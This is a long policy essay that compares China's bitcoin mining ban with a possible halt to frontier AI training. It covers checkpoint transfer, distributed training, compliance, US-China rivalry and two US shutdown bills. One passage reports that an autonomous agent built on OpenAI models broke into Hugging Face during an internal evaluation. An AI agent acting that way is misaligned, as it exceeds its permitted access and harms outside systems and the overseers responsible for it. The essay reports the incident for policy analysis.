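The June low from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance probably exaggerates the fall, because the number of blocks miners find in a single day depends partly on luck.

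After difficulty was cut to 72.1% of its previous level, each guess earned about 1.39 times as much bitcoin as before. Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* reported that the daily income from a petahash per second rose from $230 to $330 right after the cut, and described North American companies rushing to expand. By February 2026 the hash rate was around a sextillion guesses a second (Cook 2026, *Bitcoin mining difficulty*), more than five times the peak before the ban.

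When one AI developer stops, no rule makes its rivals' chips more productive. Each developer trains its own model, so a rival's progress doesn't finish the stopped developer's model. Rivals may still benefit through the market, because the stopped developer's customers need another supplier and the chips it was renting become available. A halt that lets others rent those chips could speed up the developers it doesn't cover.

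### What has to move?

Miners who wanted to leave China had to ship their machines. In June 2021, CoinDesk (2021) reported that a logistics company in Guangzhou was flying 3,000 kilograms of them to Maryland and advertising rates as low as $9.37 a kilogram. A common model, the Antminer S19 Pro, weighs about 15.2 kilograms, so the load was about 200 machines, and each cost around $142 to fly at the lowest rate. By November, 14 of the biggest mining companies had moved more than two million machines out of China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by fDi Intelligence.

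Finding somewhere to plug the machines in was harder. The chief executive of Compute North, a US company that houses other people's mining machines, expected many to sit in warehouses for 6 to 12 months while the industry built enough sites, according to The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift*. Moving could cost a company millions of dollars, and computers from China faced a 25% US tariff, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (2021).

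Large miners needed a friendly local government as well as cheap electricity, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese bitcoin miner exodus faces hurdles* reports that few places abroad offered both. Kazakhstan seemed to offer both at first. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that by November 2021 electricity shortages there had led the mining company Xive to close a farm in the south of the country and move it elsewhere.

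AI hardware is much harder to move than mining machines. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, a single rack of 72 chips can draw 140 kilowatts, as much as 47 typical mining machines, and the site has a separate building for water cooling, according to Lockwood. Such a rack weighs more than a tonne. Even the fastest builders need more than a few months to prepare a site for thousands of these racks. Epoch AI describes "under two years" from empty land to operation as extraordinary speed.

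But a developer can leave the hardware behind and send the checkpoint. For the trillion-weight model whose checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes, a link that carries 100 gigabits a second needs

14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. A link a tenth as fast needs about three hours. The other site also needs the training data, which can be larger. Thirty trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) would take up about 120 terabytes at four bytes each, and would cross the faster link in less than three hours. George and colleagues could trace the mining machines through customs records, but no customs officer records a file transfer.

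The main limit on moving a frontier training run is finding a site that can take it. The site needs enough chips, fast links between them, an owner willing to free up the chips and a government that will allow the run, and few places qualify. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States, so a US ban on frontier training would cover all five.

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is beyond the reach of a US order. Epoch AI expects its capacity to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 in early 2028. If the whole site were available and its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's, it could do in a little under four months what 100,000 H100s do in three. Matching a three-month run on all of Colossus 2 would take it at least three and a half years.

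The developer would also have to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, though Chinese developers can train on them at extra cost.

An interrupted run can therefore often move most easily to another large site in the same country. A government can prevent this by ordering cloud companies not to host the run. Since five US companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a US order might also cover many of their data centres abroad.

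### Can one run use several sites?

A developer who can't find one large cluster may be able to combine several smaller ones. The biggest AI companies already have a reason to do so. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that a single site may not have enough power and cooling for more than 100,000 chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres.

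Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it can shift different kinds of AI work around this network to keep its chips busy. If an official closed one of these sites, the job might move to another.

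The most straightforward way to split training across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data, and the sites combine their results before the next step. NVIDIA used this method to train a model with 340 billion weights at two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The two sites used about 3,000 chips in total and trained at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

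Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* worked out what a much larger version would need. The imagined run uses 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, to train a model with 72 trillion weights. Each step takes about 5 seconds of computing. The sites then have to exchange one number per weight. At 16 bits per number and 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second, this takes

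72 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds

Signals need another 0.024 seconds to cross the network, so splitting the run would lengthen it by at most 5%. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

This arrangement suits a company that can build openly. A link of that capacity could carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, and burying thousands of kilometres of fibre takes many permits. Officials who knew about the network could also cut it. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites wherever they can get the power, because long links add complexity and more things that can break.

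### Can developers manage with slower links?

Researchers have found ways to train with far less traffic between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. The sites then share how far their weights have moved. With *M* sites, the average movement is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(*w*start − *w*end)

where *w*start and *w*end are a site's weights before and after those steps. A second update rule uses Δ to improve the shared model, and every site continues from the result. Because the sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, the total traffic falls by a factor of *H*.

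This saving has a drawback, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that developers can leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, which is about 8⁴·⁴, the developer would need 1.5⁴·⁴, or about six, times as much.

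Google has since developed a version in which no site has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a central coordinator that collects updates from whichever sites are ready. The coordinator can proceed with an update from just one site, though it normally waits briefly for more. If a site drops out, the others keep training, and the missing site catches up when it returns.

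*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using links of only 2–5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models of up to 9 billion weights trained with the method scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained models.

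A trillion-weight model would be more than 80 times the size of Google's largest test, so these results don't prove that the method works at the frontier, though the team found that its performance relative to ordinary training improved as models grew. Slower links would become a constraint again at that size, since sending a trillion 16-bit numbers at 5 gigabits a second takes nearly an hour.

If the method works at that scale, closing a site would no longer stop a run. The team designed it to cope with hardware failures, and simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight independent groups of chips, 88% of the available computing time went to useful work, compared with 58% for a single group that could shrink and carry on after a failure. The software would respond to a police raid as it does to a hardware failure. If officials closed one of eight equal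 sites, the run would lose about an eighth of its speed, and each of the other seven would still have a copy of the weights. The coordinator runs on ordinary servers with no AI chips, so the developer could probably replace it if officials seized it.

A developer who had to hide would have an even stronger reason to spread out. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could together do a large training run. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips. With H100s, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the size at which Clymer's satellite classifier was reliable. Scher and Thiergart therefore put more trust in tracking chips from the factory onwards than in searching for buildings.

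In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say such fears are overstated, since only around a dozen companies own the relevant data centres, however many sites they use. This is a good argument about companies that operate openly, because a government can cover all of a company's sites with one order to the company. It is weaker for a hostile state or a secret project, the case Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

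### Could volunteers train a frontier model over the internet?

Bitcoin mining machines belong to a huge number of people who don't need to know or trust one another. If AI training could work that way, a government would have nobody in particular to give an order to.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models. The computation used by internet-based projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. Even if both trends continued, internet-based projects would need more than five years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could probably work at frontier scale but doubts that such projects will gather enough chips this decade.

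The largest volunteer computing project so far, folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it made 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. At that speed, a training run of 100 days would involve about

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ calculations

This is twice the limit of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but far below what frontier training runs use. Bitcoin shows that paying participants can attract much more hardware. Epoch AI values the network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, roughly enough to build a gigawatt AI site. Training over the internet is therefore a minor problem for a halt that covers only today's largest runs, but a serious one for a strict limit.

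### How complete does a halt have to be?

A mining ban meant to save energy still achieves 80% of its aim if it permanently closes 80% of the mines, but a field-wide halt on AI can fail if a single developer continues training.

Suppose five developers have equal computing power and equally good models. Four obey an order to stop and one carries on. The total computing power used for frontier training falls by 80%, but the remaining developer can train its next model as planned. That drop would be a very good result for a ban meant to save energy, but the policy has failed to halt frontier training and has left the developer that disobeyed without competitors at the frontier.

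Now suppose that each developer has a 90% chance of complying, whatever the others do. On average the order stops 90% of the computing. The chance that all five comply is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The more developers there are, the more reliable each has to be:

| Developers who could continue | All comply if each has a 90% chance | All comply if each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
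| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 12 | 28% | 89% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the developers decide independently, which is unlikely. If the same inspectors enforce the order on all five, they will tend to comply or defect together. In the extreme case, the chance that all five comply is 90%, the same as for one developer. Competition can have the opposite effect, because a developer gains most from breaking the halt when everyone else obeys it. If no two developers ever defected at the same time, the chance of a defection would be 5 × 10%, leaving a 50% chance that all five comply. So if each developer has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and much depends on whether a single authority can enforce the order on everyone.

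The small number of developers also helps the regulator. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a paper on spreading training more widely, attributes recent progress almost entirely to a few large technology companies with vast computing centres. China's officials had to find mines in four provinces, including some that had been moved or hidden, whereas a field-wide halt to AI training might begin with a short list of well-known companies.

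### What can a partial halt achieve?

A halt to a single training run doesn't face this problem. If officials believe one model is dangerous, they need only its developer to stop, and the other four companies can continue without defeating the purpose. The main risk is that the developer resumes the run at another site.

A halt that misses some developers can still delay progress at the frontier if those developers are behind. If the leaders stop and the best remaining developer is six months behind them, the frontier will not advance for six months, assuming that developer keeps its previous pace. The delay could be shorter if it can hire the leaders' staff or rent their chips, or longer because it can no longer copy ideas from new frontier models.

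A partial stop may be worthwhile even if some work continued elsewhere. A remaining developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would probably advance more slowly than the leaders would have. A partial stop would therefore delay progress for an uncertain length of time, and the value of that delay would depend on what governments and researchers did in the meantime.

### Would foreign rivals carry on?

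China is the most likely place for frontier training to continue if the United States stopped. Its main weakness is its chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory should narrow to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte should widen to 9 times. Together, these estimates put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

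Imports could change this quickly. Three million Nvidia H200 chips sold by the United States to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A US halt that left US companies free to sell their idle chips abroad could defeat its own purpose.

The gap between US and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chip production. Amodei puts the model gap at 6 to 12 months at most in general. Chinese developers can also use foreign chips and build on published research, so Huawei's output alone is a poor basis for estimating how long a US halt would hold back the frontier.

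Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States could control frontier development through domestic rules alone, at least for a while, if strong export controls preserved its lead and strong security stopped others from stealing its models. Without that lead, they would look to an international agreement. Concentrating chips in a few countries would also help, because fewer governments would have to join the agreement.

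### Why do Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree?

Amodei rejects a pause partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Instead of a pause, he wants democratic governments and industry to manage a slower pace of development. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

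The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development immediately, then negotiate with China. Lifland argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead over China allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Pausing first would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

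Neither side proposes that the United States stop indefinitely while China continues. They disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. If a year or so is enough, the existing lead might be long enough, and a pause would put it at risk for little benefit. If the work takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough, and an agreement is worth considerable risk. Amodei's confidence deserves some caution because he runs a company that a pause would stop, but he has also just postponed that company's next training run.

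They also differ over how a pause would affect the negotiations. Lifland expects it to make the American offer more credible. A sceptic could reply that China would have less reason to sign if the United States had already stopped. There is some sign that the two governments can cooperate. In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though an agreement to halt training would require far more of both governments.

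If Chinese developers kept their pace, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a US lead of 6 to 12 months. Lifland's plan needs early evidence of whether China will negotiate, because a long pause without an agreement would leave the United States with little of that lead.

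## Would a government give the order, and would it hold?

Even where officials could find and shut down the largest AI sites, political leaders would have to want to do so. Governments that closed cryptocurrency mines gave up an industry they had little use for, and many of them now compete for AI data centres. A mining ban is therefore weak evidence that the same government would halt frontier training.

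### What do governments want from each industry?

The Canadian province of British Columbia is a good test because the cryptocurrency mining and AI industries there both want power from the same grid, run by the public utility BC Hydro. In December 2022 the province suspended new mining connections for 18 months. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Electrical Connections for Cryptocurrency Mining*, unchecked growth in mining could have made it harder to keep electricity rates low and meet the province's electrification goals.

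In October 2025 the province moved to permanently ban new connections for cryptocurrency mining and proposed limits on power for AI. The energy ministry argued that other customers, such as mineral mines and natural gas facilities, provide more jobs and revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025). Techcouver (2025) reports that the plan also limited electricity use at existing cryptocurrency mines.

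AI companies got a ration instead of a ban. In January 2026 the Government of British Columbia (2026) opened a competition in which AI and data-centre projects bid for power. BC Hydro judges them on price and on their economic, environmental and community benefits, as well as on "data sovereignty", which here means keeping Canadian data secure in Canada. The province now has three levels of access:

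| Industry | How a new project gets power |
|---|---|
| Mineral mining, gas, forestry, manufacturing | The ordinary connection process |
| AI and data centres | A competition for up to 400 megawatts over the first two years |
| Cryptocurrency mining | No new connections |

The ration is so tight that all the winners together would get less power than the computers at any one of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database. But the province also names AI as a priority sector for economic growth, and it let AI projects that were already well advanced keep their place in the ordinary queue. It is trying to get the most from a limited supply of electricity, and halting AI work would defeat that purpose.

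China's 2021 mining ban saved more electricity in Inner Mongolia than in any other mining province, and the region now hosts Huawei's growing Horinger data centre. Russia plans to bar mining from data centres to favour AI. Governments don't always favour AI over mining, though. Venezuela's state runs most of the country's mining machines and cracks down on its private competitors.

These decisions were about electricity, however, and a government might think differently about a model it believed to be dangerous. Aviation regulators sometimes ground one type of aircraft while wanting the industry to thrive. Similarly, a government that values AI might still order a developer to halt a single training run. A field-wide halt would require the government to give up, at least temporarily, the progress it has been trying to attract.

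### How much political weight do AI companies have?

The United States matters most because it has the five largest known AI sites. Its government has tied itself closely to the industry. At the White House in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. That July, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so an order to stop training would now apply to the government's own suppliers.

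Companies and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The cryptocurrency industry's main committee, Fairshake, had already spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, although most of its money came from exchanges and investors rather than miners.

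White House policy has mostly favoured light regulation. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard to replace differing state laws, and an executive order a month later aimed to make national policy "minimally burdensome" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what prominent officials said and did after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. But Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

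Miners in the United States had some power too, as a lawsuit in 2024 showed. The EIA had used an emergency procedure to make miners report their electricity use, skipping the usual public comment period. The Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas. A judge temporarily blocked the survey in February, and about a week later the agency agreed to withdraw it and destroy any answers it had received.

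A small industry stopped the US government from asking how much electricity it used, which is a much milder step than shutting it down. The industry challenged a shortcut the agency had taken, and a more careful procedure might have survived. But AI companies have far more money at stake and would surely look for similar mistakes in an order to halt training.

We can learn little about this kind of resistance from China's crackdown. Miners there could move or hide their machines, but they had no realistic chance of getting a court to suspend the ban.

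### Could public opposition outweigh the industry?

AI companies sometimes lose political fights. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. New York has also restricted large new sites.

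This is strong evidence that local politicians can oppose the industry and keep their jobs. It is weaker evidence of support for a halt, because opponents of a data centre often object to higher electricity bills, water use or air pollution, and a developer can satisfy them by building somewhere else. The measures also mostly concern construction, and blocking a new data centre does not stop a training run in an existing one. Over several years, though, fewer sites would mean less capacity for frontier training, and officials who have already refused a data centre may find it easier to support stronger measures.

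Some people inside the industry also support restraint. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked for the capacity to pace AI research. Amodei has delayed Anthropic's next training run and wants the law to require a waiting period before developers use new models for research.

That support could help a government, because staff who agree with an order are more likely to carry it out and to report colleagues who disobey. But asking for the capacity to slow down is different from asking for an immediate stop, and Amodei rejects a general pause. The industry's divisions make limited rules more likely, but they don't make a field-wide halt likely.

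### How quickly could the United States act?

In China, the main mining provinces issued their orders within a month of the central government's announcement. Officials didn't have to persuade an independent legislature or defend the ban in a hearing. A US official who wanted to halt a training run would first need a law that allowed it, because existing powers to disconnect large electricity users are meant for grid emergencies.

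Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would give officials new powers over AI. One of them, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

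The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, would make companies maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. If a serious incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. This bill mainly covers AI systems already in use:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can an order stop training? | Yes | Not among the listed actions |
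| When can officials act? | Before or after harm, if the risk is imminent | Only after an incident |
| How long does an order last? | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated |
| How do officials check compliance? | No inspections in the emergency section | Audits, remote data or on-site inspections |
| Largest fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
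| Prison for defying an order | Up to 10 years | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could take effect as soon as officials delivered it to the developer. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent to wait. Getting the bill through Congress would be the slow part, but after that an American official could act about as fast as the authorities in Sichuan did.

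### Would either bill cover the right training runs?

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 19 days to reach this threshold, which is ten times the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

The definition leaves some doubt about the first 19 days, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with that much computation. A developer could argue that no frontier model exists until its run reaches that amount. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they define a frontier developer as one that has trained or "initiated the training" of such a model, and clearer wording would remove the doubt.

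A more serious problem is that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. The drafters presumably wanted to spare smaller developers as computing becomes cheaper. But better algorithms may let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials would then have to ask Congress for a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid this by having experts regularly revise their limit.

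The AI Kill Switch Act measures size by cost. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2.74 per H100-hour and 6 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second (30% of an H100's top speed), this comes to

($100 million ÷ $2.74) × 3,600 × 6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ calculations

which is slightly below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more calculations, so this limit will rise unless officials change it in their yearly review. The company must also sell access to the system and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A secretive developer with no customers would escape the bill entirely, however dangerous its model was.

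The AI Kill Switch Act lists actions including stopping inference, ending users' access and shutting down the system. An order to stop all inference might interrupt reinforcement learning, but pre-training could continue. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, which is sensible for an investigation but leaves the developer able to resume.

A recent accident shows how much depends on how a law defines an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. The bill excludes events that occur in "structured testing", so it is doubtful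 that it would cover this accident, though a lawyer might argue that a test stops being structured once the agent breaks into another company.

### Could the FRONTIER Act halt the whole field?

The FRONTIER Act is designed to halt one training run at a time. Each order must name a developer and its models, and describe what makes the models dangerous. An official who wanted to stop five developers would need evidence against all five, and evidence that one model was dangerous might not be enough to stop a rival's run.

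Within those limits, a developer would find it hard to avoid an order by moving the work. If it sent the checkpoint to another data centre and resumed training there, it would still be breaking the law. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue, which should include a cloud company that knew of the order and still hosted the run. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

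Officials would have less help discovering that this had happened. The emergency section provides for lawsuits and penalties but no inspectors. Other parts of the bill would require the largest developers to give independent auditors access to their records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The auditors might notice continued training, but checking compliance with an emergency order isn't their main job.

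The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who lacked the evidence for an order couldn't cite that risk to cut a site's power instead. A separate law would give them another route only if it expressly referred to this section. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could use this one to challenge orders made under that act.

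### Is Congress likely to pass them?

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to work on it in September and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

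Other AI bills have moved slowly too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 of them had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy had a kill-switch bill, Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections.

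The FRONTIER Act is also part of a dispute over state regulation that has little to do with shutdowns. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on the states. A legislator who supports emergency orders could therefore vote against the bill that creates them because it restricts state regulation.

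On 19 November Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not published the accompanying bill text by the end of the month.

The bills' prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. He has argued that Congress could pass his bill before then. If it doesn't, both bills will expire with the current Congress and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Senate would also have to pass any bill, and the president could veto it.

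The United States and China therefore differ partly in what their legal systems allow and partly in motive. Congress can act quickly when enough members want the same thing, but four months after the Hugging Face break-in, members had not agreed on a power to stop training or to switch off models in use.

### Would the fines deter a developer?

The proposed fines would be enormous for a miner, but a large AI developer could afford them. A gigawatt of H100s earning $1,957 per megawatt-hour brings in

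1,000 × 24 × $1,957 ≈ $47 million a day

At the higher prices that cloud companies advertised in October 2026, the figure is about $60 million. A gigawatt of mining machines earns only about $1 million a day at $40 per megawatt-hour.

| Daily fine | Compared with a gigawatt of H100s | Compared with a gigawatt of mining machines |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (FRONTIER Act) | 17–21% of revenue | about 10 times revenue |
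| $20 million (AI Kill Switch Act) | 33–43% of revenue | about 21 times revenue |

Only the first row applies to an order against training. The $10 million limit applies per violation, so a court might impose more if the developer and its cloud company both broke the order, or if the developer broke it in several ways.

Chip revenue is only a rough guide to what a developer gains by disobeying. A developer forced to stop training can use its chips to serve customers instead, so it may lose much less than their full rental value. But the finished model could be worth far more than the rent, especially if rivals have obeyed.

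Another way to judge the fine is to treat it as an addition to the cost of the run. For a 90-day run at $2.74 per chip-hour, the totals would be:

| Size of run | Chip rent | Maximum fines at one violation a day | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion | 152% |
| 1 gigawatt of H100s (714,000 chips) | $4.2 billion | $0.9 billion | 21% |

The fine would be a greater burden on smaller runs, although larger ones are probably more dangerous. For a run using about 152,000 H100s, the daily fine would equal the chips' daily rent of $10 million. For any larger run, the fine would be less than the developer was already paying for chips. A fine that grew with the size of the run would avoid this problem.

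The FRONTIER Act's second remedy would let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance. The court would have to do so if the developer had broken the emergency order or was about to. A company that also ignored the court would risk being held in contempt, and judges can keep raising contempt fines until it obeys.

### What would criminal penalties change?

A company can pay a fine from its profits or pass the cost to shareholders, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or wilfully directed or persuaded others to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

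The threat of prison would be a bigger problem for a frontier developer than for a small miner. One person can secretly run a few mining machines in a rented shop, but a frontier run needs engineers to keep it going, managers to approve the spending and a data-centre operator to supply the chips. If some of them refused to risk prison, the developer might be unable to continue even if its chief executive was willing.

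Prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant broke the order wilfully, which would be difficult if the order was vague about which experiments it covered. They would also have to be willing to bring the case, and the attorney general serves under the president, who can pardon federal crimes. So the threat of prison makes an order much stronger while the administration supports it, but may add very little if the administration changes its mind.

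It also does little about developers abroad. A US court can't easily imprison an engineer in another country if that country's government doesn't want to extradite them.

### Could the courts block a halt?

The main constitutional objection predates both bills. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied that no US government body had clear legal authority to impose one, and predicted that companies would immediately challenge any moratorium in court, even one passed by Congress.

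Brookings raised two constitutional issues. Congress's power to regulate commerce between states and with other countries has limits, and the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as their freedom of speech. From that right, Brookings drew a "good (though untested)" argument that a company with lawfully obtained data has a right to train a large model on it.

The FRONTIER Act would name the official who can give the order, which would answer the point about authority. It also seems written to meet the commerce objection, because it defines frontier developers as companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Companies that buy chips from around the world and sell their models nationwide would find it hard to argue that they fall outside that definition.

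The free-speech objection is harder to dismiss. The government could argue that an emergency order restricts the operation of a dangerous machine and doesn't punish anyone for an opinion. A January 2025 Supreme Court decision helps its case. The court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. It accepted that the law might burden speech, but found that national security justified it and that it wasn't broader than necessary.

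TikTok's case was unusual because it involved a foreign adversary's access to Americans' data, and the court stressed that its ruling was narrow. An order against one model, backed by evidence that it could help someone build a weapon, would probably be fairly easy to defend on similar grounds. A ban on all frontier training, already harder politically than halting a single run, would also be harder to defend in court because it would cover models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

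The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder for a developer to get an order suspended quickly, the way the miners did with the EIA survey. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The developer would first have to go through a Commerce Department hearing. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, DC, could hear the case, and the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

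The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself is unconstitutional, so a developer could raise the free-speech argument on the first day. A judge who found it convincing might suspend the order. Much of the bill's protection against delay would then depend on an argument that no court has settled.

Brookings also argued that a moratorium would be nearly impossible to enforce without whistleblowers, because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many other uses. That argument is much less convincing for a moratorium on only today's largest runs, whose sites outsiders can find, than for a strict limit that also covers small clusters.

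### How long could an order last?

The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a full written finding, which could last 90 days. The two together give

45 + 90 = 135 days

or about four and a half months. The Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. Keeping one model halted for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. For five developers, that makes 25 separate decisions, 20 of them with full findings.

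The developer could also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. If the danger had passed or the developer had met the conditions in the order, the Secretary would have to lift it.

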